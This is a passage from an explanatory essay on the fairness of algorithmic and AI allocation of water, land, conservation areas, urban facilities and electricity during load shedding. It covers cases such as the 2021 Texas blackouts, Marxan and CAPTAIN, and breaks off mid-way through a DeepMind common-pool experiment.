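Automation is meant to ease the old conflict between farms at the head of a canal and those at the tail. Karnataka in southern India, for example, has fitted its Narayanpur Left Bank Canal with remotely controlled gates. But whether farms at the tail benefit depends on how engineers program the gates.

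Suppose five branches of a canal each order 20 units of water, but only 80 arrive. Under "upstream control", each gate keeps the water just above it at a set level and passes on the rest. The first four branches can take their full 20 units, and the last gets nothing. Under "downstream control", each gate responds to the water level below it, so the downstream end keeps drawing water and the shortage appears at the upstream end. Giving every branch 16 units requires a separate instruction to cut all the orders. An engineer might choose between the two control methods to prevent overflows or save on construction, without realizing that the choice also favors some farmers over others.

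Twin Falls shows that better equipment doesn't necessarily leave more water for users outside the system. The company, which has more than 1,000 miles of canals and over 4,000 headgates, has installed automation and computer monitoring, and more of its farmers use sprinklers than ever before. The coalition's expert estimates that on-farm efficiency is about 80% with sprinklers, compared with 50% when fields are flooded. Yet the company has still diverted around 1.1 million acre-feet a year for thirty years, and the cities argue that its overall efficiency has declined since 2006.

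The cities also cited the 2009 to 2020 rise in flows back to the river as a sign of waste. That evidence is weaker because the measurements included natural flow from side creeks. The coalition's expert agreed that operational spills had grown, but said the factors holding down overall efficiency were hard to quantify.

Whatever the cause, well owners got no relief from the improvements. The demand formula starts from past diversions, so it would credit well owners with savings only after the company diverted less. Company-wide totals also don't show whether farms at the tail gained. To find out, an operator would need to compare deliveries to the first and last branches before and after automation, in both dry and wet years. Ostrom found that permanent headworks in Nepal weakened the bargaining power of farmers at the tail, which is a good reason to make this comparison before removing the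 tasks that farmers share.

### Farms and chip plants

Semiconductor factories need large amounts of very pure water, and in some dry regions they now compete with farms for the water supply. Virginia Tech researchers including Feras Batarseh and Lauren Pincus have built an AI model to help policymakers manage this competition, according to Water Online's *As National Drought Deepens, A New AI Model Helps Balance Water Demands* (2026).

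The choice of outcome variable in such a model can settle much of the argument over who gives up water. Suppose a chip plant and a farm each withdraw 10 units from a river. The plant returns 7 units as treated wastewater, while the farm returns 4. Their withdrawals are equal, but the farm consumes 6 units, twice the plant's 3. Consumption is usually the better measure for users further downstream, provided that the wastewater is clean and returns to the river above their intakes. If the plant discharges below their intakes, withdrawals matter more. Neither measure accounts for how much food or how many jobs the water supports.

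In Virginia Tech's *AI can predict and plan ahead for drought*, Batarseh says AI agents could learn by trial and error to balance aims such as water conservation, stable crop yields and energy use. Stable yields mostly serve farmers. A town that shares the river would want its own water supply included among those aims, and a chip company presumably would want the same for its supply.

### Learning to irrigate one farm

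Much AI research on irrigation deals with a single farm, so these conflicts don't arise. Xu and He (2025), in *NDRL*, used reinforcement learning to schedule water and nitrogen fertiliser for cotton in Xinjiang, north-western China. They calibrated a crop simulator with field trials from 2023 and 2024. One learning agent then picked broad amounts for each pair of irrigation dates, and another adjusted the daily amounts in response to signs of crop stress.

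The reward was mainly the cotton yield, with small bonuses and penalties based on how well water and fertiliser matched the crop's needs. A large penalty applied if total irrigation reached 537 millimetres, the amount used on the farm's control plots. This limit was set without calculating how much water the farm's neighbours needed.

Simulated yields rose by 4.7% in both years over the best competing method, and yield per unit of irrigation water rose by 5.6% and 5.1%. These figures imply that irrigation water use fell by less than 1%. Nearly all the benefit was extra cotton for the farm, with almost no water saved for other users.

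The field trials contain information that would be more useful for dividing water among farms. In 2024, plots that received 17% less water (445 millimetres instead of 537) and the same total nitrogen yielded about 8% less (6,829 kilograms per hectare instead of 7,414). If an irrigation district had similar figures for all its farms, it could estimate how much yield each would lose from a cut. It would still have to decide whether to take more water from the farms that would lose least, and whether to pay them for it.

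## Allocating land, where no two parcels are alike

Unlike water and electricity, parcels of land aren't interchangeable. Elkind, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021) point out in *Keep Your Distance* that a plot near the sea can be worth far more than one of the same size and shape in a desert. A parcel's value also depends on its surroundings, since a clinic is of little use without homes nearby. Mistakes in allocating land also last longer. An irrigation district that cuts a farm's water too much this year can send it more next year, but a city that clears a street market to build a school can't easily put the market back.

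### Dividing six fields among three parties

The sharing rules for water divide a quantity, but equal areas of land can have very unequal value, and a valuable area can have a useless shape, such as a strip 5 metres wide and 500 metres long. Elkind and colleagues therefore let each party put its own value on every part of the land. They compare what it receives with its "maximin share", a standard that Budish introduced in 2011. To find this share, a party imagines cutting the land into as many usable pieces as there are parties and then receiving the worst one. The maximin share is the most it could guarantee itself this way. With $n$ parties, and $v_i(P_j)$ for the value that party $i$ puts on piece $P_j$, it is

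$$\text{MMS}_i = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\ \min_{j}\ v_i(P_j).$$

In the invented example below, six fields run from a river up to a ridge. Each party spreads 60 points over the fields and must receive adjoining fields.

| | Field 1 (river) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (ridge) | Maximin share | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable grower | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 36 (fields 1 and 2) |
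| Herder | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 25 (fields 3 and 4) |
| Solar company | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 36 (fields 5 and 6) |

The grower's best imaginary division is field 1 (worth 24 points), field 2 (12) and everything else (24), so the grower's maximin share is 12. In the actual allocation, everyone gets more than a third of the total value because they want different things. If all three were vegetable growers with the same values, no division could give each of them a third, or 20 points, but some division could still give each at least 12.

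Plots often need a gap between them, for access or to stop crops from cross-fertilising. An earlier paper by the same team, *Mind the Gap* (2020), proves that everyone can still get their maximin share if the land is a single strip. On a two-dimensional map this can be impossible. Suppose four springs form a square. A herder values only the northern and southern springs, and an orchard owner values only the eastern and western ones. Opposite springs are 120 metres apart, neighbouring springs are about 85 metres apart, and plots must be at least 100 metres apart. Each party could divide the land into two plots with one of its springs in each, so its maximin share is one spring. But any spring the herder gets is less than 100 metres from both of the orchard owner's, so one of them must go without a spring they value.

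Elkind and colleagues therefore weaken the guarantee by having each party imagine dividing the land into more pieces than there are parties. If all plots are square, $4n-5$ pieces are enough for $n$ parties, so each of three parties can be sure of a plot at least as good as the worst of the seven pieces it imagined. Ten parties would need 35 pieces. If plots can be rectangles of any proportions, the general formula gives 2,176 pieces for ten parties, which guarantees very little. The team doesn't know whether these numbers are the best possible, according to AIhub's *Allocating fair shares of land* (2021).

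Limits on plot shape apply to the imaginary division as well as the real one, so they can give some land uses a hidden priority over others. If an agency allows only square plots because they suit houses, a herder who needs a long corridor to the river may have a maximin share close to zero, and almost any plot would then count as fair to the herder. Like the equal-awards rule, the method also treats a village that registers as one party the same as a single farmer.

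### How Marxan chooses places to protect

Governments that create nature reserves must choose places that together contain enough of each habitat, and closing a place usually takes away somebody's access. Many use Marxan, which *Addressing distribution equity in spatial conservation prioritization for small-scale fisheries* (Kockel, Ban and colleagues, 2020) describes as the most widely used decision-support tool for conservation planning.

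Planners divide the map into small units and enter the habitats in each unit and the cost of protecting it. They also set targets, such as 20% of all seagrass. Marxan then searches for the set of units with the lowest score. *Beyond Marine Reserves*, which applied the program to 13 commercial fisheries in British Columbia, gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \sum \text{unit costs} + b \sum \text{boundary costs} + \text{penalties for missed targets}.$$

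A larger $b$ favours compact reserves over scattered ones. The program can't test every combination of units, so it adds and removes units at random. It keeps changes that lower the score. Early in the search, it also keeps some that raise the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre plan.

In this basic version, people's losses enter the score only as costs, and the planner decides which losses to count. Suppose a bay is divided into six units, each with 10 hectares of reef, and the target is to protect 20 hectares. The southern units lie beside a village. The numbers, which are invented, are the yearly values of commercial fishing and of the village's customary harvest.

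| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Commercial 9, customary 0 | Commercial 6, customary 1 | Commercial 8, customary 0 |
| South | Commercial 2, customary 9 | Commercial 1, customary 8 | Commercial 3, customary 7 |

Ignoring boundaries, the cheapest plan depends on what the planner enters as a cost.

| What the planner counts | Units closed | Commercial loss (of 29) | Customary loss (of 25) |
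|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial income only | South-west, south-middle | 3 | 17 |
| Both uses | North-middle, north-east | 14 | 1 |
| Both uses, and each group must keep at least 60% | North-middle, south-middle | 7 | 9 |

All three plans protect the same area of reef. When the cost layer includes only commercial income, the village loses two-thirds of its harvest and the program calculates a total cost of just 3.

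Published studies differ in which costs they count. *The Crowded Sea* based its costs for Israel's Mediterranean waters on revenue from commercial fishing and from oil and gas operations. *Ecoregion-Based Conservation Planning in the Mediterranean* also estimated the losses of people who fish for recreation or to feed themselves.

### Which fishers lose their grounds

Kockel and colleagues tested how much such omissions matter in Sogod Bay in the Philippines, where nobody had mapped small-scale fishing. In 2015 and 2016, 779 fishers from 79 communities drew the areas they used for each of 24 fishing methods. Existing local counts of fishers were inconsistent, and some left out women, who make up about 27% of the bay's roughly 9,000 fishers.

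The team used a version of Marxan that can set a separate target for each group. The program had to protect 20% of every habitat and keep open at least 75% of every fishing ground in its data. The researchers then checked each plan against the full set of 863 grounds, one for each fishing method in each community.

| Fishing data in the program | Grounds that lost more than a quarter of their area | Largest losses |
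|---|---|---|
| All 17 near-shore methods, by community | None | 25% or less |
| The five most common methods, by community | About 2% | 93% of one community's pot-trap sites |
| All 17 methods, merged by municipality | About 5% | 61% to 80% in four cases |

All three plans met the habitat targets, so checking conservation alone would have revealed no problem. Merging communities harmed more fishing grounds than leaving out the rarer methods did. A municipality can keep three-quarters of its trap sites even if one of its villages loses nearly all of its own.

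Including every method and community increased the protected area by an average of 4.7% compared with the second plan and 7.6% compared with the third. These increases seem modest, but the study measured only lost area, not lost catch or how easily fishers could move elsewhere.

*Incorporating Conservation Zone Effectiveness for Protecting Biodiversity in Marine Planning* found a larger increase in the cost of reserves, 14% to 21%, when the plan treated traditional fishing grounds equally. Without targets for those grounds, one kept less than 40% of its area open while another stayed fully open. *Efficient and equitable design of marine protected areas in Fiji* (Gurney, Pressey and colleagues, 2015) found that the trade-offs between conservation, catches and equity were mildest when each group of fishers had its own objective. Planners who know who the groups are can therefore do better by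 giving each its own objective than by adding all their losses together.

### Rezoning the Great Barrier Reef

Between 1999 and 2004, the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority used the reserve-design software Marxan to help redraw the zones of an area about the size of Italy. It wanted to extend the zones closed to fishing so that they included examples of every habitat, while limiting the harm to existing users. Staff combined biological, social and economic data to generate options, and MPA News, a newsletter on marine protected areas, describes Marxan as instrumental in designing the new zones. The closed zones met a 20% target for almost every habitat.

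Planners had to refine the software's plans to produce the final map. PANORAMA's *Use and limitations of decision support systems/tools* explains that the software couldn't directly apply even a simple rule such as a minimum reserve size. The data also often lacked the social and economic values that mattered most for public acceptance. Some stakeholders distrusted a model they didn't understand. Day's (2020) thesis on the rezoning describes a contentious process involving two levels of government, several industries and the reef's Traditional Owners, the Indigenous groups with customary ties to it.

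The authority says it achieved both its aims, but it is not a neutral judge of its own plan. The public process at least gave users missing from the data a chance to object. That stage would be just as necessary with a faster program.

### CAPTAIN and its successors

Marxan normally produces a single plan from a single set of data. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes CAPTAIN, a tool built with reinforcement learning that can select places to protect one at a time as species, climate and human pressure change. Marxan by default searches for the cheapest plan that meets its targets, whereas CAPTAIN aims to minimize the number of species lost within a fixed budget.

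CAPTAIN's developers compared it with Marxan, which they adapted to work with a fixed budget. CAPTAIN did better in 64% of 250 simulations when both programs spent the whole budget at once, and in 77% when both added one area at a time. The developers also tested the programs on data for 1,517 tree species in Madagascar. The plan protected at least a tenth of every species' range in 68% of CAPTAIN's runs, compared with at most 2% of Marxan's.

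In the Madagascar test, the cost of protecting a place rose with the level of human disturbance there. A forest where people only gathered food or medicine would therefore have cost less to protect than heavily cleared land, so the people who had done the least damage could be the most likely to lose access.

The wrong objective can also defeat the purpose of a reserve. When the developers rewarded CAPTAIN for the total area protected, it selected the cheapest places, and its reserves lost 13.6% more species than randomly selected ones.

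*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) extended the program to choose degraded land for restoration. In simulations, a policy that valued carbon but not biodiversity reduced the extinction risk of 30% of species. Giving biodiversity even a small weight raised that share to more than 70%. As with minimum river flows, whether an interest was included mattered more than its exact weight.

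The team then applied the method to South America's Atlantic Forest. It estimated the cost of restoring each place by averaging three scaled measures: travel time to the nearest town, elevation and crop value. Land that is low-lying, close to a town and poor for crops therefore has the lowest estimated cost. The formula does not account for who lives on the land or for customary use. The team acknowledges that accurate costs would require more detailed data, but its examples are expenses such as fencing and site management, not local people's loss of access.

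Even the training method can change who loses access, so a fishing community could lose its waters because of a technical choice unrelated to fishing. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) tested new ways to train CAPTAIN on marine data from New Zealand. In the simulations, 102 of 583 species would be threatened without protection. Two of the new methods each reduced this to 15, but their maps differed by 48%. The team trained each version only once, so the exact difference may change if training is repeated.

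This could also let planners look for the map that displaces the fewest people among those that protect species about equally well. Someone would first have to add data on the people affected, because, as Quintero Ossa and colleagues note, the model doesn't represent the legal, political and stakeholder processes that turn a recommendation into a protected area.

### City layouts learned by trial and error

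Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to lay out neighbourhoods. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to place schools, hospitals, offices, shops, parks and other facilities on a map. After placing everything, it received the reward

$$r = \alpha \times \text{Service} + \text{Ecology}.$$

"Service" measured how many kinds of facility residents could reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, and "Ecology" measured coverage by parks and green space. When the program also planned roads, a separate reward scored their density and connections. Changing the weight $\alpha$ and the required facilities produced very different neighbourhoods. One plan scored 0.71 for service and 0.60 for ecology, while another scored 0.43 and 0.89.

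Eight professional planners redesigned the same two Beijing neighbourhoods, each about 4 square kilometres. The program outscored all of them on both service and ecology. In one neighbourhood, it scored 13.6% higher than the best planner on service and 15.4% higher on ecology. The program had trained on more than a million plans using the same scores, which makes this result less surprising.

The team also asked 100 designers with postgraduate-level training to choose between pairs of plans without knowing who or what had made them. In most pairs they had no clear preference, though the program's plan won some by a wide margin. The test shows that the plans look competent to designers, but it included no residents, so it doesn't show whether people would want to live with them.

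The score leaves out some differences between residents. It counts residential blocks within 500 metres of each kind of facility, so a block with 3,000 residents can count the same as one with 100. The program also kept the existing homes, roads and parks but treated the other land as vacant. A shopkeeper or workshop owner on that land had no claim in the model, and the score included no penalty for moving them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real plans must deal with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification, and argue that programmers can add such constraints by blocking certain actions. That could protect a particular site, but someone would first have to list the people who use it.

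Later projects have changed the goals more than the method. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) maximises the estimated value of the benefits ecosystems provide. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the Beijing model for ignoring building density and whether development is feasible in built-up areas. *Intelli-Planner* (2026), tested on neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, has a language model recommend a use for each site. Its reward gives every measure equal weight, so a group whose needs appear in two measures counts twice.

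### Language models in the role of residents

Some researchers have tried to bring residents into planning by simulating them. In *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, Zhou, Lin and Li (2024) had language models play a planner and residents in a land-use task with 1,000 distinct interests. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, 2024) describes the procedure. The simulated planner drafts a plan, simulated residents with different profiles comment on it, and the planner revises it. To save time, only some residents speak in each round while the others listen.

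*Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes another variant that simulates daily life under a plan, interviews the simulated residents, and then plans again.

These discussions cost little and are quick to repeat, which could help a planner spot an obvious gap before a public meeting. But the residents are simulated, so they can't refuse to move or point out a footpath that is missing from the map. Whoever writes the profiles also decides which residents are represented, so unregistered tenants are left out if no profile describes one.

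Even a complete set of profiles may misrepresent residents. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* (2025) warns that language models can give biased or flattened portrayals of people, especially members of marginalised groups, and that users may be unable to tell when simulated people differ from real ones enough to matter. A city could check by showing the same plan to real residents and comparing their objections with the simulated ones, group by group. It would need to do this before construction starts, while it can still change the plan.

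## Cutting power when supply falls short

A grid operator short of power may have only minutes to act. Generation and consumption must match at every moment, or equipment starts to shut down and the whole network can collapse. Operators prevent this by cutting off some users, which is called load shedding.

### Circuits and neighbours

The operator usually tells each utility how much demand to shed, and the utility opens switches at its substations. A switch typically controls a whole circuit, the line that supplies a neighbourhood's homes and businesses. A household's chance of losing power therefore depends on who shares its circuit. A home on the same circuit as a hospital may keep power throughout an emergency while a home across the street, on a different circuit, loses it.

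A household's needs may count for much less. Customers of Bluebonnet, a Texas electricity cooperative, can register if they rely on life-sustaining equipment, but Bluebonnet's *Critical load program* warns that registration does not exempt them from rotating outages.

Protecting some circuits lengthens the outages on the others. Suppose a utility with 100 units of demand has to cut 30. If 40 units are on protected circuits, the utility can rotate outages among the circuits carrying the other 60, and each of those loses power half the time. If 70 units are on protected circuits, the circuits carrying the other 30 stay off until the emergency ends.

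Network losses and congestion can also expose customers in some places to a disproportionate risk of cuts, as Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) point out in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*. If a line loses a tenth of the power sent along it, cutting 9 units at the far end saves 10 at the power station. So, as with rooftop solar, a program that only minimizes the total amount cut tends to disadvantage the people at the far end.

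### Texas in February 2021

Just after midnight on 15 February 2021, record cold caused a series of equipment failures in Texas. The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered utilities to cut power to some customers. More than 4.5 million customers lost power between 14 and 18 February, many of them for days, and an estimated 250 people died.

Utilities followed state law and spared circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites, which also kept the power on in nearby homes. They gave this as a reason some neighbourhoods had power while others went without it in the cold.

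In the white paper *Frozen Out in Texas*, Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues (2021) used satellite images of lights at night to identify blackouts, because outage figures were publicly available only for whole counties, which can hold millions of people. They compared the brightness of each patch of ground, about 450 metres across, with its usual brightness, and counted an unusually large drop as a blackout. Snow reflected so much light that Texas looked brighter during the storm than before it, so they corrected for this and then matched the results to census data for more than 15,000 small areas, most with fewer than 2,000 residents.

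The same team later published a peer-reviewed version, *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah and colleagues, 2023). It uses a more careful method and differs considerably from the earlier version.

| | 2021 white paper | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for usual brightness | Six monthly averages | Daily images from 13 months, without cloudy or brightly moonlit ones |
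| Drop that counts as a blackout | 2 standard deviations | 1.6, which best matched the county outage figures |
| Blacked out in areas with the largest minority share | 47% | 33% |
| Blacked out in mostly white areas | 10–11% | 18–19% |
| Reduction in the odds of a blackout where an area has a critical site | 0–6% | 16% |

The gap shrank from more than fourfold to slightly less than twofold. The later figures deserve more trust, partly because the team checked them against independent records. They correlated strongly (0.94) with one utility's outage counts for 51 Austin postcodes. In Houston, the method flagged 73% of the map squares where voltage sensors had recorded an outage, and 89% of the squares it flagged had a recorded outage.

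A University of Houston survey found a smaller gap, with 72% of Latino and African American respondents reporting an outage compared with 66% of white respondents. The survey counted outages of any length, whereas the satellite images were averaged over several nights and mainly detected long ones. The groups may therefore have differed more in how long they lost power than in whether they lost it.

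Blackouts affected 22% to 24% of people at every income level, so poverty does not explain the gap. After Shah and colleagues adjusted for other factors, wealthy areas with large minority populations were the most likely to lose power.

### How much the hospitals explain

Sparing critical sites did favour white neighbourhoods somewhat. In poor and middle-income areas, Carvallo and colleagues found over four times as many critical sites per 1,000 residents where the population was mostly white as where the minority share was high. But they conclude in both versions of the study that these sites do not account for the gap.

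A rough calculation supports them. Even if every mostly white area had a critical site and no high-minority area did, reducing the odds of a blackout by 16% would lower the rate only from 33% to about 29%, still far above the observed 18% to 19%.

This does not fully rule out the utilities' explanation, because the studies recorded whether a critical site stood in a census area, not which homes shared its circuit. A hospital's circuit may run into the next area, while homes behind the hospital may be on another line. The studies therefore probably understate how much protected circuits mattered. Testing the explanation properly would require a map of the circuits and a record of which ones each utility switched off.

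Much of the gap also reflects which counties lost power, since southern and eastern Texas had more blackouts and larger minority populations. But even within counties, each additional percentage point in an area's minority share raised the odds of a blackout by about 1% in one of the models. Shah and colleagues suggest that the causes may include where power stations and transmission lines failed, past underinvestment, poor maintenance of local lines, and how ERCOT and the utilities distributed the cuts. Satellite images cannot show whether a line broke or a utility switched it off.

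Older decisions may also have contributed. In 1928 Austin's city council created a "Negro District" east of downtown. Natasha Harper-Madison, who represented part of East Austin on the council in 2021, said in E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* that the inequities were "built into our infrastructure". If segregation influenced where the city put hospitals and strong power lines, a utility could reproduce its effects without considering race.

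### What Texas has changed

Texas now divides the required cut among utilities according to their past peak demand in each season, under a statute published by FindLaw. This is the proportional rule, but it applies only between utilities, and each utility still chooses which of its own circuits to switch off. Goodwin's 2023 bill, *An Act relating to the equitable distribution of involuntary load shedding events*, proposed that utilities report to the counties and cities they serve, as well as to the regulator and ERCOT.

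Texas also requires ERCOT and the regulator to run load-shedding exercises with the power companies every summer and winter, according to Texas Public Law's *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.077* (2021). Another provision, in FindLaw's *Critical Natural Gas Facilities and Entities*, gives priority to certain gas facilities. This makes sense because many power stations burn gas and cannot run if the facilities that supply it lose electricity. But every addition to a priority list leaves less for everyone else, as the Dutch regulator found with its connection queue.

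A 2025 law, S.B. 6, does more to spread the burden by letting utilities disconnect data centres and other non-critical users of 75 megawatts or more during load shedding. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG said in Utility Dive that this could prevent a repeat of 2021, when millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running. If each home uses 3 kilowatts, disconnecting one 75-megawatt site frees enough power for 25,000 homes.

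The rule covers only sites connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. The regulator has imposed similar conditions on individual projects. The law firm White & Case describes an order that requires a data centre beside a wind farm to disconnect fully if ERCOT tells it to in a transmission emergency.

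### Leximin on a network

Researchers have proposed ways to share outages more evenly, including rules that account for the network's layout. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) illustrates the problem with three households that each need 2 units of power from a total supply of 4. Households 1 and 3 connect directly to the power station, but household 2 can receive power only through household 1.

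If all three households had direct connections, the operator could rotate through the three possible pairs, and each household would have power two-thirds of the time. On this network, households 2 and 3 can never have power together, because household 1 would have to be on as well and the three would need 6 units. The operator can do best for the worst-off by supplying 1 and 2 half the time and 1 and 3 the other half, which gives household 1 constant power and the others power half the time.

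This is the leximin solution. The operator lists the households' connection times under each timetable from shortest to longest and prefers the timetable whose shortest time is longer. If those are equal, the operator compares the second-shortest times, and so on. Switching household 1 off while 3 is on would connect everyone for exactly half the time, but it ranks lower under leximin because it shortens household 1's time without lengthening anyone else's. Leximin preserves household 1's advantage, which comes entirely from its place on the line.

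Finding the best timetable is hard even without a complicated network. Suppose five households need 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 units, and the supply is 16, exactly half their total. To give every household power half the time, the operator must use the entire supply at every moment, which requires finding a group that needs exactly 16. Here 6 and 10 work, and so do 3, 5 and 8. But 40 households can form more than a trillion groups. Hartman and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that experts believe have none.

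They offer an approximation for tree-shaped networks, where only one path runs from the station to each home. Their algorithm gives each household a value and looks for the most valuable connected group that the supply can serve. It solves this simpler problem repeatedly with different values to produce a timetable. The operator chooses a tolerated error, $\varepsilon$, and the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the network gets larger or $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

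With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the worst-off household gets at least 95% of the longest time any timetable could guarantee. In the three-household example, that is 28.5 minutes an hour instead of 30. The guarantee is weaker for everyone else, because if the worst-off household gets even slightly more than 95%, the definition sets no further minimum for the second worst-off.

The model also assumes that supply and demand stay constant, that a household gains nothing from having only part of its demand met, and that only total connection time matters. It requires a switch for each household, which would let a utility keep a hospital's power on without also protecting all its neighbours from cuts.

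### The price of fairness

Sharing outages more evenly, like sharing a river more evenly, can lower the total benefit. If $U$ is the total under the most efficient plan and $F$ is the total under a fairer one, de Carvalho and colleagues write the price of fairness as

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{U-F}{U}.$$

Their 2026 review of distribution networks gives no figures of its own, so the numbers have to come from individual studies, which don't all measure the effect of fairness in the same way. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) measures the percentage increase in the amount of power cut instead of the percentage decrease in the power delivered. Suppose customers want 100 units, the efficient plan delivers 90 and the fairer plan delivers 85. The fairer plan delivers 5.6% less power, but it increases the amount cut by 50%, from 10 units to 15.

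Giving homes equal hours of power barely reduced the total hours delivered in a study of Nigerian households. *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026) used hourly demand data for 367 homes over 13 weeks and set each day's supply at that day's average demand. Its method forms groups of homes whose combined demand fits within the supply, puts every home in the same number of groups, and powers each group for an equal time. Every home had power for about 1,951 of the 2,184 hours. The best earlier method by total household-hours delivered only 0.1% more, but its worst-served home had power for 1,920 hours, 123 fewer than its best-served home.

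Rotating outages among larger zones can cost more. In *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), a schedule that gave every zone equal turns without power was 29% more expensive than the cheapest schedule.

Sharing power cuts more fairly increased the total cut most when the grid was damaged. Sundar and colleagues simulated 9,765 combinations of five broken lines on a small test network with ten groups of customers. Minimising the total cut usually put most of it on a few groups. Doubling the weight on two of them mainly moved the cuts to other groups and left inequality almost unchanged.

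The team then required a minimum level of equality, $\varepsilon$, which here means something different from the error in the leximin algorithm. If $d_i$ is the power cut from group $i$ and $n$ is the number of groups, the cuts must satisfy

$$\left(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\right)\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}\;\le\;\sum_i d_i .$$

One group can bear the entire cut at $\varepsilon = 0$, and all the cuts must be equal at $\varepsilon = 1$. In the worst scenario, the total cut rose by 24% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, by 142% at 0.5 and by 402% at 0.9. Equal cuts were possible in only 634 scenarios.

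Limits on where power can flow probably explain much of the difference from the Nigerian result. The Nigerian study assumed that power saved in one home could supply any other. On a damaged grid, the saved power may not be able to reach other homes, so the extra cut makes one group worse off without helping another. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022), a study of shut-offs to prevent wildfires, notes that blacking out everyone would count as completely fair if equality were the only goal. Leximin avoids this because it never makes someone worse off just to match their neighbours.

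An operator may also want to limit particular kinds of inequality. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) caps how disproportionate the cut at any one location can be and limits how closely the cuts follow chosen characteristics of the locations. After the Texas blackouts, the minority share of each location's population would be an obvious characteristic to test.

### Hours, energy or harm

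Someone must decide what to measure before any of these methods can identify the worst-off household. In an example from Baghel and colleagues, three homes need 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts and the supply is 5 kilowatts. The table compares a plan that equalises hours of power with one that distributes energy more equally. Energy is in kilowatt-hours per hour of the timetable.

| Home's demand | Time on, equal hours | Energy, equal hours | Time on, more equal energy | Energy, more equal energy |
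|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 67% | 0.67 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 kW | 67% | 1.33 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 3 kW | 67% | 2.00 | 40% | 1.2 |

If every home gets power for the same number of hours, the smallest user gets the least energy. The other plan leaves the largest user without power for the longest time and reduces the total energy delivered by 15%. Whether that is fair depends on why the home uses so much, which may be because it has a large air conditioner or because nine people live there.

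The Nigerian data show the same trade-off on a larger scale. The best method for equalising energy gave the worst-off 28% more energy than a method based on equal hours, but delivered about 3% less in total. Energy for the worst-off is the sum of the smallest amounts received by any home without constant power in each hour of shortage, so the worst-off home may differ from hour to hour.

Harm is the hardest of the three to measure. Earlier researchers who used the Nigerian data estimated "comfort" from how much electricity a home used at the same hour over the previous four weeks. That estimate can reflect when a family usually cooks, but not whether a small, steady load is keeping someone alive. It can miss the people who suffer most, as can the money values that planners assign to lost electricity.

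Even if the Texas outages had been shared equally, they would have harmed some neighbourhoods more than others. Robert Bullard, a professor at Texas Southern University, told E&E News in *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* that predominantly Black neighbourhoods have more sick people when the power fails. Many dialysis centres closed during the blackouts. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, reports that a third of Austin's emergency calls about carbon monoxide came from one neighbourhood with a high proportion of immigrants and refugees. To limit harm, an operator could supply medical equipment and heated shelters first, then rotate the remaining power by hours.

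### Getting the power back

Utilities also have to decide where to send repair crews first. Sending them wherever they can restore the most power quickly may leave remote communities until last. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) tries to even out waiting times by giving each crew its own territory.

Assigning every fault to the nearest crew can leave one crew with eight repairs and its neighbours with none. The researchers instead adjust the crews' territories until each has the same expected number of faults, based on the utility's past records. Each crew then plans its route and revises it as new faults appear. The researchers tested this on simulated networks, not with real crews.

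Equal numbers of faults don't guarantee equal waits, since a rural crew may drive for an hour between repairs. If the utility failed to record many of a neighbourhood's past faults, the method would predict too few there and assign its crew too large a territory, which could lengthen residents' waits. The method also counts every fault equally, whether it cuts off one farmhouse or a thousand flats, so the utility would still have to decide how much the number of people waiting should count.

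## Letting a trained policy or a language model allocate

A utility that gives each repair crew a territory follows a rule that its engineers wrote and can read. With reinforcement learning, training produces the rule instead. An official can also ask a language model for an allocation without giving it a rule. With either method, someone has to work out afterwards whom the system favours.

### A planner trained to manage a field of flowers

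In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a program at Google DeepMind to share out a common pool among groups of four people, who played online for money. The pool was a field of up to 200 flowers. In each round, the program offered each player some flowers. The player kept part of them as earnings and returned the rest. The returned flowers grew by 40% and went back into the field, which could not recover once it was empty. If everyone kept 29% of each offer, the other 71% would grow back to the original amount and the game could go on indefinitely.

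The team compared the planner with a family of simple rules. Let $R_t$ be the number of flowers in the field in round $t$, and let $c_{i,t-1}$ be the number that player $i$ returned in the round before. The player's offer is then

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}.$$

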